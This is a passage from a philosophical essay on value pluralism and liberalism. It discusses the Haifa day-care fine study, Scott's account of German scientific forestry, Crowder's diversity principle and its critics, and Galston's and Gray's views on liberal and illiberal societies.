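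"A Fine Is a Price" mentions another experiment that gives some support to the explanation based on social norms. Participants received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test, and some were promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer. That group did worse than the group promised nothing extra. Participants had no punishment to fear that the offer could have ruled out, so a change in how they saw the task is a more natural explanation. But the experiment tested a small reward in a laboratory, and it does not show what the parents in Haifa were thinking.

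Other researchers have questioned the day-care data. Econlib quoted the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein in 2005 as saying that nobody had tried to check the assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk with the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reported a repeat with ten centres over 18 weeks. This time the researchers recorded each family's lateness and arranged for Rubinstein to be able to telephone the managers. Lateness again rose under the fine, and it rose further, this time significantly, after the fine ended. The increase was greatest in families that had often been late before, which makes the displacement look smaller, because these parents had shown the least consideration to begin with.

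The repeat remained a short unpublished draft, and doubts have continued. In *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Nick Brown said he found it hard to believe that the original study took place exactly as described, partly because the number of children in each centre seemed not to change over twenty weeks. A reader replied that the paper gives only one figure for each centre, which may be the number enrolled. Independent researchers could resolve more of these doubts by repeating the experiment than by studying the paper further.

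The closest thing to an independent replication in real centres found the opposite result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 children's leisure centres in January 2013. Late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained that it was introducing the fine because lateness caused trouble for staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin think these features preserved the moral reason for punctuality and may even have strengthened it. But parents also risked losing their child's place, which was worse than a fine, so the explanation from information fits the result equally well.

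Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, described the day-care situation to people on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked how they would behave. Respondents said a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits when it ended. This is weak evidence against the Haifa result, because people may not know in advance how a fine would affect them, and few would want to say that it would make them less considerate.

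The Haifa study is therefore some evidence that a price can displace consideration for others within an institution, though the information explanation has not been ruled out. The Asnières study suggests that much depends on how the institution introduces the price. Neither study measured anything outside the centres, and a father who has begun to treat the teacher's time as something he can buy may be as considerate as ever to his neighbours. A conclusion about societies would require evidence on whether people who live with many prices become less considerate where there are none, which counts of late parents don't provide.

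### A forest managed for timber

The political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with a simplification that lasted for more than a century. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from the state's forests, so they needed to know how much timber the forests would yield. People who lived nearby also used the forests to graze animals, gather fruit, kindling and medicinal plants, cut poles and bedding, make charcoal and collect resin. The officials recorded these uses in their accounts only where they brought in revenue.

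Scott describes an early method the foresters used to count trees. Assistants walked side by side through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and drove a nail of the matching colour into every trunk. They knew how many nails they had started with, so they could count the ones left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained. Foresters then combined such counts with tables for a standard tree to estimate the timber in a whole forest.

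At first the foresters used the measure to describe the forest, but then they began to change the forest to fit it. They cleared the undergrowth, reduced the number of species, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows, often Norway spruce alone. Such a forest was easier to count, fell and sell, and men with little training could manage it from a plan. The first generation of spruce grew very well, and foresters in other countries copied the method.

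The trouble took about a century to become clear, because a spruce takes some eighty years to mature. Scott explains that the first trees grew in rich soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The second generation grew in poorer soil, without the plants, insects and fungi that had replenished its nutrients, and he cites an estimate that yields fell by 20 to 30 per cent. Trees of one species and one age were also more vulnerable to storms and pests. German foresters later put up nesting boxes for birds and introduced ant colonies to replace what their predecessors had cleared away.

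The pluralist's complaint about this case is that the villagers lost grazing, medicines and other uses of the forest. Those losses began with the first planting, when the method was most successful, and the complaint would be just as strong if the spruce had flourished for ever. The case is often told as a story about foresters who ruined their own timber, but that part supports pluralism very little, because it shows only that they planned badly for the one thing they wanted. Someone who valued nothing except timber would also regret the failure of the second generation, and would have kept the mixed forest if he had understood the soil.

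The case is good evidence of displacement within an institution. The officials measured one thing and rebuilt the forest around it. Whatever they had not measured was lost if it took up room or got in the way of felling, and where they kept villagers out, they suppressed the villagers' uses of the forest. None of this required any forester to believe that grazing and medicine were worthless. Formal work on optimisation has since identified conditions under which attributes missing from an objective fare badly.

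Outside the forest administration, timber did not fully displace the forest's other uses. Scott notes that villagers went on grazing their animals, taking firewood and making charcoal, and that the foresters never fully carried out their plans. The Prussian and Saxon states and their subjects also had aims other than timber. A society is also harder to reorganise than a forest, because people can object to the plan or break its rules.

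Scott uses the forest as a parable, and the rest of his book concerns larger schemes, including Soviet collective farms and the resettlement of villagers in Tanzania. He argues that such schemes became disasters only when administrative simplification was combined with great confidence that science could redesign social life, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. Where people can resist, they may go on valuing many things even if officials measure only one. Scott chose schemes that had failed, so readers cannot infer from them how often a society with one leading purpose keeps its other values.

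## Whether more values make a better society

A society loses something when one value crowds out the rest, but that doesn't mean societies should pursue as many values as they can. Williams claimed only that having more genuine values makes a society better to that extent. George Crowder later based a general principle on this claim, and critics have mostly attacked his version. Before he defended this principle, Crowder argued that pluralism gives no support to diversity.

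### Crowder's principle

In the 1994 article that prompted Berlin and Williams's reply, Crowder examined six values that might connect pluralism with liberalism. As Berlin and Williams describe his strategy, a value connects the two only if pluralism supports the value and the value supports liberalism. Crowder denied that pluralism supports diversity, one of the six. He thought diversity was only one good among many, so a pluralist could always ask why people should not choose something else.

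Crowder began to move away from this position in a 1996 response, and in *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002) he argued the opposite. Boutland (2017), in *Liberalism and Pluralism*, calls the book an about-face and follows the dispute through his later writings.

Crowder now starts from the claim that there are many goods, each valuable for its own sake as a part of human well-being, and none inherently better than the others. He infers that people have reason to pursue each of these goods, and therefore to pursue many of them. In 2007 he concluded that pluralists should promote as many goods as possible in a given situation, which he called the "principle of maximum diversity". In *Value Pluralism, Diversity and Liberalism* (2015) he wrote more loosely that it is generally better for a society to embrace "a greater rather than narrower range of values". He still derives a norm of value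 diversity from pluralism in a later book, *The Problem of Value Pluralism*.

Crowder supports the principle with a comparison to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of human capabilities, the things people need to be able to do and be to live a full human life. He thinks a society that fosters more of these capabilities is better than one that fosters fewer, and better still if people can interpret each capability in several ways. One of the capabilities is affiliation, or living with and for other people. On this view, a country where people can find affiliation in a family, a monastery or a ship's crew is better, other things equal, than one where they can find it only in a family.

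Crowder accepts that no society can pursue every good at once. He says a good society gives its members as many ends to choose from as it can, and limits the choice only when it has a good practical reason. Suppose an island surrounded by dangerous waters has one teacher, who can run either a school of navigation or a school of music. The danger is a good reason to choose navigation. If a second teacher arrives, the danger is no longer a reason to leave out music, and on Crowder's principle the island should teach both.

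The philosopher Robert Talisse objects that people cannot endorse all goods equally, as Crowder asks them to. A concert pianist, a sculptor and a mechanic each need a different kind of dexterity, and someone who trains her hands for one may make them unfit for the others. Boutland thinks this misreads Crowder, who says that goods have an equal claim on people until a particular situation forces a choice, not that anyone must live by all of them. Crowder's principle is about what a society makes room for, and a town can have a pianist, a sculptor and a mechanic without any resident being all three.

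A more serious problem is Crowder's step from the value of each good to the value of having many goods. A person who has reason to read each book in a library doesn't obviously have reason to read as many as possible, since she might do better to read a few well. Talisse argues this point in several ways.

### By what standard more is better

Talisse, who is not a monist, defends what he calls epistemic pluralism in *Pluralism and Liberal Politics*. On this view, some conflicts between values cannot be decided at present, but further argument or information might resolve them. He rejects the stronger pluralism of Berlin and his followers, which holds that some conflicts cannot be resolved this way. He thinks these pluralists cannot consistently say that more values make a society better.

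Talisse asks what "better" could mean in Williams's conclusion. Someone might answer that a society with more permissible ways of living has more liberty and is therefore better. Talisse replies that this makes liberty what Rawls called the first virtue of social institutions, the standard for judging all societies. Liberty would then be a super-value. He thinks the same would happen if the answer mentioned justice, equality or fairness instead.

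This reply does not adequately answer Williams. A person can say that a society is better for having more liberty without saying that liberty decides which society is best, just as she can say that a house is better for having a garden and still buy one without. Williams wrote "to this extent", so he needed only a respect in which one society is better. Crowder's claim that a wider range is *generally* better is more vulnerable to the reply. He is judging whole societies, so he has to explain the basis for that judgment when a society gains one value by giving up some of another.

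Talisse also considers the answer that a society with more values has more good things for its members to enjoy. Boutland reports his counterexample, which compares two museums. One shows only the most important Impressionist paintings, while the other is much larger and shows art from many periods, including Impressionism. If having more goods available made something better, the larger museum would obviously be better. Talisse thinks that nobody can say so without first deciding what museums are for. If a museum should give visitors a sense of the history of art, the larger museum is better, but then historical completeness has become the super-value for museums.

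The example is persuasive partly because it leaves open what the larger museum lacks. Its Impressionist rooms may be worse, with minor works where the small museum has masterpieces. A visitor may also value spending an afternoon with a single movement and nothing to distract her. In either case, each museum is better than the other in some respect, and a pluralist need not say which is better overall.

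Suppose instead that the general museum has equally good Impressionist paintings in an equally quiet wing, and a room of Persian miniatures upstairs. It now seems better than the small museum because the miniatures are worth seeing. We don't need to appeal to historical completeness or any other purpose that all museums share. So Talisse is right that showing more kinds of art does not in itself make a museum better, but he is wrong that only a first virtue of museums could make the larger one better.

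Someone could rank societies by their diversity without treating diversity as a "super value", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for something to which all other values reduce. She need not believe that mercy and knowledge are forms of diversity, so she could still think that there are several basic values. Her ranking would, however, conflict with the claim that no general rule settles every conflict between values. Crowder's principle is open to this objection only if he uses it as a general rule for settling conflicts, and he says that practical circumstances can give good reasons for narrowing the range of values.

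Crowder himself describes goods as components of human well-being, which might make well-being look like a super-value. He answers that he uses the word for the human setting in which all the basic values have their place, not for a further value alongside justice or friendship. This answer is consistent, but if well-being is only a setting, nobody can use it to measure how much good a society gains by adding a value. The case for adding a value then has to rest on that value alone.

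### From each value to many

Talisse has also accused pluralists of deriving an "ought" from an "is". As Ye (2016) explains in *To Infer Liberalism from Value Pluralism*, Talisse treats pluralism as a description of the world and calls it "prescriptively barren" because a description alone does not establish what anyone should do. On this view, the fact that there are many values does not show that there ought to be more, just as the fact that there are many rivers does not show that there ought to be more rivers.

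Ye replies with the case of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond and concludes at once that she ought to help. Logic alone does not require this conclusion, since the fact that the child is drowning is consistent with walking away. In Ye's view, her own ends and moral feelings connect the fact with the conclusion, and practical reasoning ordinarily works this way. The reply shows that people can reason sensibly from facts to actions, but only if they have the relevant ends. A ruler who doesn't care whether his country has any music would not have to draw Crowder's conclusion.

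Crowder's own answer is simpler. Boutland quotes him as saying that the argument moves "from value to value". His premise, that certain goods each contribute to human well-being in their own way, is already a judgement about what is worth having. Someone who accepts that music is a genuine value has therefore already accepted that it counts in a society's favour. Crowder seems right on this point. The indifferent ruler can still deny that music is a genuine value, but then he rejects the premise, and the charge about "is" and "ought" no longer matters.

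Talisse thinks this answer misses his point, which concerns a fallacy of scope. He compares Crowder with Aristotle, who observed at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that every action aims at some good and appeared to conclude that all actions aim at the same good. The inference fails because each action might aim at a different good. Talisse thinks Crowder makes a similar mistake. Even if many different values contribute to human flourishing, it does not follow that people can flourish only where many values are available.

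A diner can eat well without ordering all twelve dishes on a menu, even if each might make a good dinner. Likewise, a fisherman may live very well in a village with few arts and no scholarship. Talisse's objection would refute Crowder if Crowder had said that nobody can flourish without a wide range of values.

Talisse's objection has less force against the claim that a wider range of values is better, because something can be an improvement without being necessary. The objection is strongest if values are different ways of reaching the same result. Fifty sports can all keep people fit, and a town with ten of them may gain no fitness from adding the other forty. But pluralists deny that music, mercy and knowledge all lead to the same result. If they are right, a village without music lacks something that mercy does not supply, however well its people live. The objection would then support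 only the weaker point that such a lack may be small and that a society may have good reason to accept it.

### Diversity as one value among others

The political theorist Matthew Moore claimed in 2009 that the argument cannot be repaired, because nobody can defend both pluralism and the superiority of a particular set of values. Boutland treats his essay, *Pluralism, Relativism and Liberalism*, as the most explicit statement of the case against Berlin, Williams, Crowder and their allies. Moore says that they all treat some value, or combination of values, as important enough to rank whole systems of values, although pluralism rules out any such ranking.

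People who live by value system A care only about knowledge, those who live by B care about knowledge and mercy, and those who live by C care about honour, piety and loyalty. Someone who ranks C above B because it has three values instead of two is comparing the systems by a measure that has nothing to do with any of those values. Pluralists are supposed to have no such general measure.

The same difficulty arises in comparing individual lives. A doctor might do only one kind of good, healing the sick, while a colleague heals fewer patients but also paints and coaches a football team. It would be odd to say that the colleague must have the better life because he does three kinds of good, and odder still to tell the first doctor that she ought to leave some patients untreated so that she can learn the cello.

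Anyone who appeals to diversity to rank such cases seems to face a dilemma. If diversity is one value among others, it is incommensurable with healing and loyalty, and she has no general reason to prefer it to them. If it is a higher value used to rank the others, she has given up pluralism.

Crowder had made much the same complaint in 1994, and Berlin and Williams had answered that pluralists can argue for diversity without making it supreme. They suggest that the objection looks strong only if one imagines people choosing one value at a general level and excluding the rest. Pluralists would have no clear reason to choose diversity over solidarity once and for all, but pluralism neither requires nor permits such a choice.

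Suppose a town has three sports grounds and one house where people go for silent contemplation. The council could sell the house to pay for a fourth sports ground. A councillor might object that the town already has plenty of room for sport, whereas contemplation would disappear. This appeal to diversity is a good reason that the other councillors can weigh. During an epidemic, the same councillor might agree to turn the house into a hospital. She would have put diversity above sport in the first case and below safety in the second, without a rule that ranks the three.

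Pluralists disagree about how much diversity matters. Crowder argues that a single uniform law may produce more diversity of values than a collection of local legal systems. Polanowska-Sygulska, in *Diversity and Decency*, replies that this may be true but was never her concern, because Berlin wanted a decent society above all. Their disagreement as pluralists suggests that a pluralist can defend diversity without treating it as supreme.

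The reply answers Moore's charge of contradiction, but it gives up some of what Crowder wanted. If diversity is one value among others, its defenders can't say in advance that the society with the wider range of values is better. They must argue for diversity case by case, and they may lose.

Boutland tries to keep a more general claim by separating personal values from political ones. Courage and honesty are qualities of people and the lives they lead, while the rule of law is a quality of states. Boutland proposes that only personal values are incommensurable with one another in Berlin's sense, and that diversity is a political value. A state then has reason to make room for many kinds of life because it cannot rank them, and it can prefer diversity without preferring one kind of life to another.

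Boutland's proposal works well for the doctor, who can devote herself to healing while her country meets the demand for variety by making room for painters and football coaches too. It works less well for conflicts between political values. A government that wants diversity may also want national solidarity or equal treatment, and these aims can conflict. Berlin's favourite example, the conflict between liberty and equality, concerns what a state should do. If political values can also be incommensurable, Moore's question about lives applies to governments as well, and Boutland has not answered it.

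The councillor could have argued instead that contemplation is worth having and that the town would lose it, without mentioning diversity. An old puzzle is whether a world with one angel and one stone is better than a world with two angels. If someone thinks an angel is worth far more than a stone but still prefers the first world, she values variety for its own sake. Someone who wants to keep the house of contemplation may care only about contemplation and the other things the town would otherwise lose, not about variety. Much of the dispute about super-values rests on the assumption that anyone who defends many values must also value their variety. The next comparison does not depend on that assumption.

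### Comparing societies value by value

Suppose we can rank societies separately by how much knowledge, mercy and music they have, but cannot compare an amount of one value with an amount of another. Crowder (2006) describes each incommensurable good as "its own measure". Each society gets three numbers, for knowledge, mercy and music in that order. Zero means that the society lacks the value, and the other numbers show only order. A society with 8 for knowledge has more of it than a society with 5, but the difference of 3 does not measure how much more. An 8 for knowledge cannot be compared with an 8 for mercy.

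A society that scores (8,5,0) on knowledge, mercy and music is better than one that scores (8,0,0), because it has some mercy and the other has none. We can judge this without deciding how much mercy is worth in terms of knowledge, since both societies have the same amount of knowledge and neither has any music.

The society (5,4,2) cannot be ranked against (8,0,0) in the same way, because it has more mercy and more music but less knowledge. Saying which is better overall requires judging whether the mercy and music are worth the lost knowledge, and the scores don't measure that. The two societies are not equally good either. If they were, a small increase in knowledge would make the single-valued society better, but (9,0,0) is just as hard to rank against (5,4,2) as (8,0,0) was.

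The table shows how this method differs from counting the values that a society has and from adding up its levels.

| Societies | Value by value | Counting values | Adding levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8,5,0) and (8,0,0) | (8,5,0) is better | (8,5,0), by 2 to 1 | (8,5,0), by 13 to 8 |
| (5,4,2) and (8,0,0) | Unranked | (5,4,2), by 3 to 1 | (5,4,2), by 11 to 8 |
| (8,5,0) and (5,4,2) | Unranked | (5,4,2), by 3 to 2 | (8,5,0), by 13 to 11 |
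| (8,5,0) and (1,1,0) | (8,5,0) is better | Tie, 2 to 2 | (8,5,0), by 13 to 2 |

The totals in the last column are meaningless because the numbers record only order. The table could just as well use 50 and 80 for the levels of knowledge it writes as 5 and 8. The society (5,4,2) would then have a total of 56 and (8,0,0) a total of 80, which would reverse the ranking in the second row although neither society had changed. The verdicts in the "Value by value" column stay the same under any relabelling that keeps the order.

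This comparison answers Talisse's demand for a standard. The society (8,5,0) is better than (8,0,0) because it has more mercy, and mercy does not have to be the supreme value to count when the two are equal in the other values. The comparison also avoids Moore's dilemma, because diversity is neither one of the three values nor a value above them. It does not commit the fallacy of scope, because it does not claim that the people of (8,0,0) cannot flourish. It is also consistent with the claim that no general rule settles every conflict between values, because (8,5,0) and (8,0,0) present no such conflict, and the method does not rank pairs that do, such as (5,4,2) and (8,0,0).

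It does assume that each value improves a society, other things equal. Philosophers call a general version of this principle Strong Pareto, and some have offered counterexamples to it. Loyalty within a corrupt police force is a good test, because officers who become more loyal to one another will hide one another's crimes more effectively. A defender of the principle can say that other things are not equal here, because justice suffers. But a critic may say that loyalty among such officers is worth nothing, even apart from its effects. If the critic is right, the worth of a value can depend on which other values accompany it, and more of it is not always an improvement.

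A society at (8,0,0) may also be unable to reach (8,5,0). If it could, it would not be Pareto-efficient, since it could have more mercy without giving up anything else. In practice, values compete for time and money. If the judges who learn to show mercy would otherwise have written works of scholarship, the society may only be able to reach (7,5,0), which is unranked against (8,0,0). More is therefore plainly better only when there is waste, as in the village that keeps its doors barred long after the epidemic has ended.

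Crowder goes further and says that a wider range of values is generally better. He could argue that a society which has put all its effort into one value can usually take up another while losing little of the first. A city whose scholars work fourteen hours a day might lose almost no knowledge if they spent one of those hours on music. This is plausible where effort brings diminishing returns. But nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether a fall in knowledge from 8 to 7 is a small loss, or whether it matters less than the music gained. Somebody has to judge that for the actual city. People may often favour the wider range, and Crowder's generalisation would then summarise many such judgements, but they would still have to judge the next case for themselves.

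Comparing societies value by value does not support judging them by how many values they have. A society that is better than another value by value has at least as many values, because it cannot lack anything the other has. But a society with at least as many values is not always better value by value. Counting ranks (1,1,1), a society with a little of each value, above (8,8,0), which has far more knowledge and mercy but no music. Counting also treats (8,5,0) and (1,1,0) as equals, although the first has more of both values.

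The count also depends on how finely people divide values. Suppose that one society has knowledge and music, and another has only mercy. By counting, the first society is ahead. If someone divides mercy into forgiveness, leniency and compassion, the second is ahead by three to two, though neither society has changed. Dividing a value can also affect comparisons made value by value. One society may be more forgiving than another but less lenient, so two societies that could be ranked before the division may be unranked after it. But as long as more of each part means more of the whole, dividing a value cannot reverse a ranking.

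The same point bears on what Crowder meant by promoting "as many goods as possible". Suppose a society must choose between a life of religious devotion that leaves room for nothing else and a life that combines scholarship, trade and music. If the principle requires the largest number of values, the society must give up devotion, because three is more than one. If the principle only forbids leaving out a value that could be added without loss, the society may choose either. Comparing the two lives value by value supports this weaker requirement. A pluralist who recommends scholarship, trade and music over devotion has to argue for them on their merits, and a believer can argue for devotion in reply.

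## Whether the argument favours liberal societies

Suppose a society is better, to some extent, for realising more genuine values. This favours liberal societies only if they realise more of these values than other societies. "Liberal" has a broad sense here. Crowder's definition, which Baltzly (2014) quotes in *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism (And Two Cheers for Classical Liberalism)*, includes the equal moral worth of individuals, individual liberties and rights, limited government and private property.

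Berlin argued more directly, in 1958, that freedom is valuable because people cannot avoid choosing between ultimate ends. Crowder objects that the necessity of choosing does not by itself make choosing valuable. If such choices are often painful, as Berlin stressed, people might reasonably want to face fewer of them, and a government could arrange that by reducing their liberty. Berlin also thought that pluralism rules out a perfect society. That is a good reason to reject Marxism, but conservatives don't expect a perfect society either, and they would manage conflict through tradition rather than individual rights. Crowder wanted an argument that also favours liberalism over conservatism, and he thinks diversity provides one.

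### Freedom and the number of values

Crowder argues that pluralists should promote many values and that liberal societies do this best. Where people are free to worship, publish, trade and form associations, a minority can keep up a value that the majority ignores. If most people in a town care only about trade, a dozen others can still run a choir without asking permission, whereas they would need the elders' approval in a town where elders decide which pursuits are worthy.

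Crowder argues that the liberal ranking of values, which gives special weight to liberty and toleration, leaves room for an exceptionally wide range of lives. He does not claim that liberal societies are neutral between values, since he thinks every political system ranks goods in some way. He calls the market "one of the great engines of value diversity", but admits that it favours self-reliance and competitiveness and tends to neglect solidarity and social justice. He therefore thinks a vigorous market is probably necessary for a diverse society but not sufficient.

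The argument is more convincing about suppression than about neglect. Liberal freedoms prevent a government from closing a choir, but they don't give people the time or the wish to sing in it. The American law schools that gave up their missions in order to climb the rankings were legally free to keep them. Showing that liberal societies realise more values, rather than just permit more, would require comparing what people do with their freedom to what people do in other societies. Crowder makes it plausible that free people pursue more values, but he doesn't make this comparison.

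The values that people pursue must also cohere. Crowder says that when goods conflict, people should consider what package of them is "desirable and coherent" in the particular case. If a town lets a brass band rehearse next to a house of silent contemplation, it provides for both music and contemplation, but the noise will stop almost everyone from contemplating. The town could have both if the band rehearsed across the river. Coherence doesn't especially favour liberal societies, though. In a village where work, marriage and festivals all follow one religion, the values may fit together better than they do in a liberal city, where shop hours clash with worship and careers with family life. Crowder's argument therefore requires the city to combine more values than the village, with enough coherence for people to realise them.

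Treating freedom only as a means to diversity raises another difficulty. A ministry of culture might find that nobody makes lutes or studies Sanskrit, and order some citizens to take up each. Its country could then have more values than a free country where people let both die out. The ministry could not secure every value this way, since it cannot order two people to be friends, and a man forced to become a monk may pray without devotion. But people forced to learn lute-making could still become excellent at it.

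The diversity argument alone might favour the ministry, but Crowder can still object to it because he has a separate argument for personal autonomy. No rule or tradition settles every conflict between values, so people must rely on their own judgement, and he thinks liberal institutions support this best.

### Galston and the freedom to live by one's own values

The political theorist William Galston bases his argument on how people may treat one another rather than on how many values a society contains. Galston (2004) argues that no single ordering of values is best for everyone, so a state may act against the great evils of human life but may not force its citizens into one pattern of living. He defends "expressive liberty", a presumption that individuals and groups may live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning, within the range of lives that are legitimate under pluralism.

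Galston and Crowder would disagree about how to treat some communities. Suppose a religious farming community forbids instrumental music and ends schooling at fourteen. Crowder would object to its narrow range of values, and he wants its members to be able to judge its customs for themselves. Galston would let it keep its rules as long as its members could really leave. He requires such groups to allow an effective right of exit, but he does not require them to respect all the familiar liberal rights internally, as Green explains in *Liberal Pluralism*, a review of Galston's 2002 book of the same name.

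Crowder replies that nobody can really leave a group without being able to judge independently of it, so Galston may have to require personal autonomy after all. Crowder is right that the right to leave is not enough for someone who has never heard of another way to live. But such a person might need only some savings, a marketable skill and a fair idea of life outside the group, rather than a habit of questioning everything their parents taught them. Galston can therefore require some education without requiring the full autonomy that Crowder favours.

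Baltzly has the opposite worry, that a state which treats liberal ideals as authoritative is more likely to interfere with associations that do not share them, and so finds it harder to accommodate many ways of life. The disagreement is narrower than it may seem. As Daniel Weinstock points out in *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, liberals who stress autonomy and liberals who stress toleration agree that a life without much autonomy can be valuable. Both can admire a nun who has vowed obedience, but they disagree about whether she must have chosen her vows autonomously.

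### What incommensurability leaves open

Richard Arneson denies that value pluralism supports Galston's presumption. In *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism* (2009), a comment on one of Galston's papers, he argues that the incommensurability of values is not a reason to tolerate diverse ways of life or to protect people's freedom to choose among them.

An example shows why the inference is doubtful. Suppose that the lives of farmers and fishermen realise incommensurable goods, and that a government orders the sons of fishermen to become farmers. If the two lives cannot be ranked, the government cannot defend the order by saying that farming is better, but the sons cannot object that fishing is better either. They can object that they wanted to fish and that the government has no business choosing for them. That is a good objection, but it does not depend on pluralism, because it would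 be just as good if both lives were valuable only for the pleasure they gave.

Green makes a similar point about tolerance, which Galston understands as not using force to prohibit a practice. Green thinks that most plausible theories of value support a presumption against prohibition. Even a utilitarian can defend it, as John Stuart Mill did when he argued for tolerating Mormon polygamy. Green adds that many groups also want more than tolerance, such as public money for their schools, and that a presumption against prohibition does not show that anyone must pay.

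Pluralism still helps Galston by removing one common excuse for coercion, that the government knows the single best way to live and is leading its citizens to it. A government that conscripts farmers because the country is short of grain doesn't rely on that excuse, so Galston needs another reason to condemn it. Arneson's objection has less force against Crowder's diversity argument, which gives a positive reason for freedom, the values that free people go on to pursue. But that argument holds only if people do pursue more values when they are free.

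### Values that liberal societies erode

John Gray, a political philosopher influenced by Berlin, used pluralism to argue against Berlin's liberalism. As Green reports the argument, negative liberty, or freedom from interference by others, is on Berlin's own view only one of many incommensurable goods. Illiberal societies have less of it but may have more of another good, so they are not necessarily inferior.

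Baltzly uses the courtly virtues of medieval aristocrats, such as chivalry, to illustrate how this could happen. Someone born in a modern democracy can be brave and courteous but can't live a courtly life, because that requires a social order with inherited ranks. When liberals abolish those ranks for the sake of equality, chivalry disappears too, even if nobody bans it.

The aristocratic society had more chivalry, and the liberal society has more liberty and equality. If chivalry was a genuine value, comparing the two societies value by value does not rank one above the other. Most people today would say that the liberty and equality were worth the loss of chivalry, and a pluralist can agree. But this judgement depends on what each society offers, and the fact that one of them is liberal is not enough to justify it.

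The same method limits Gray's objection because, as Green notes, some political arrangements are better than others when compared value by value. A dictatorship that closes temples and theatres, and is no safer, richer or more united than its liberal neighbour, is simply worse. Gray's objection therefore supports only those illiberal societies that realise some value better than their liberal rivals.

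Gray has sometimes gone further, arguing that people can resolve conflicts between values rationally only by appealing to the way of life they already share. Crowder answers that this confuses pluralism with cultural relativism, because goods, not whole cultures, are incommensurable. All cultures recognise some of the same goods, so people can criticise a tradition for leaving many of them out. He adds that people within one tradition can reasonably rank its values differently, so citing the tradition will not end their disagreement. Gray's later work accepts something like this for conflicts between traditions.

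Crowder's answer lets a critic say that aristocratic society treated its peasants unjustly, whatever its customs were. It doesn't show that every illiberal society is worse overall than every liberal one. In his *Reply to Galston and Crowder* (2013), the political theorist Alex Zakaras argues that a pluralist can coherently defend illiberal institutions. The pluralist would have to say which values the institutions realise and why those values are worth the lost liberty.

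Galston's reply to Gray, as Green explains it, is that people may choose narrow or unfree lives for themselves, but may not conscript others into them or stop members who have lost their faith from leaving. Knights could therefore practise chivalry with willing companions, but they could not force peasants to support them. This seems a better objection to aristocratic society than counting its values, though it relies on a principle about what people may do to one another, which a monist could also accept.

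### Many values in one society or in many

Crowder and Gray both favour diversity, but of different kinds. According to Crowder, Gray reasons that if there are many goods, there must be many valuable ways of combining them, and so many legitimate cultures. Crowder would prefer many cultures that are each internally diverse. It may be impossible to have as much diversity as one would like both among cultures and within them.

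Two imaginary worlds each contain three societies, ranked separately for devotion, martial honour and scholarship. The scores are invented and show only order. In the specialised world, a monastic society scores (9,1,1), a warrior society (1,9,1) and a scholarly society (1,1,9). In the mixed world, all three societies score (5,5,5). In this example, a value exists in strong form at 8 or above, and people can seriously pursue it at 5 or above.

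| | Specialised world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of each value anywhere | (9,9,9) | (5,5,5) |
| Values in strong form somewhere | 3 | 0 |
| Values people can seriously pursue in their own society | 1 | 3 |

Someone who cares about what exists anywhere in the world has reason to prefer the specialised world, while someone who cares about what people can do where they live has reason to prefer the mixed one. Williams wrote about what a society neglects, and each specialised society does badly by that test because it gives hardly any room to two of the values. But if all three societies became mixed, nobody anywhere would have devotion, honour or scholarship in strong form.

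The example assumes that a value suffers when it shares a society with others. This is doubtful for scholarship, since mathematicians can work perfectly well in a city full of musicians and merchants. If the mixed societies could also reach 9 for scholarship, specialising would not improve scholarship. The specialised world is better in some respect only if some values need a society that concentrates on them, and Williams's remark that certain values fade in the presence of others suggests that some do.

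Baltzly points out that nobody could campaign for office all day, withdraw to a monastery in the evenings, and get the full benefit of either life. This shows only that a monk needs a monastery, and a liberal country can have monasteries. A monastic ideal would need a whole society if its value also depended on neighbours keeping the same fasts, or on laws that stopped trade during prayers. Martial honour is more likely to need a whole society, because warriors may want everyone around them to regard courage as the highest virtue, and those who train all day need other people to grow their food.

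Those other people may get very little from the arrangement. A peasant who feeds the warriors has no share in their honour and is not free to become a scholar. His daughter might make a good mathematician, but the scholarly society across the mountains is no use to her if guards turn her back at the pass, or if she can't afford the journey or speak the language. In that case she has none of the three values, even though the world contains all of them in strong form.

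People in the mixed world can lose something too. A man with a vocation for complete devotion finds only a diluted form of it, and moving won't help because every society is alike. His loss is real, but he can look for companions and start a community. The warriors stop the girl from leaving and make her family work for an ideal they may not share, so she can complain of coercion as well as loss.

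Opening the pass would show how much the warriors' ideal depends on force. If most people stayed, the warrior society could keep its honour while the girl left to study. But if the peasants left and the warriors had to grow their own food, that would show their honour had relied on people who could not refuse. Such reliance would violate Galston's rule against conscripting others, however splendid the warriors were.

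The case is harder if the monastic society consists entirely of willing members who care a great deal about its shared fasts and silences. If a third of them leave to become traders and later return to open shops, those who stayed lose the shared life they valued. It doesn't follow that the monks may stop people from leaving, since they would be keeping a shared way of life by holding people who no longer want to share it.

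Exit helps children much less than adults. Green objects that Galston starts from people leading their own lives and ends up allowing some people to direct the lives of others. Deciding to leave school is different from removing someone else from school. Galston says that parents on average understand their children better than officials do. Green asks whether a pluralist can believe this of religious parents with a sceptical child, or hearing parents with a deaf one. If the monastic society teaches its children nothing about the outside world, they may stay all their lives without ever having had much choice. It would have to educate them more broadly, even if this somewhat weakened the concentration that its ideal needs.

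A world could also have mostly mixed societies and a few specialised ones, with open borders and decent schools throughout. Such a world would probably lose the forms of martial honour that depend on forced labour. It might keep much of the value of monastic life if enough people wanted that life after learning about the alternatives.

### What Williams claimed for liberalism

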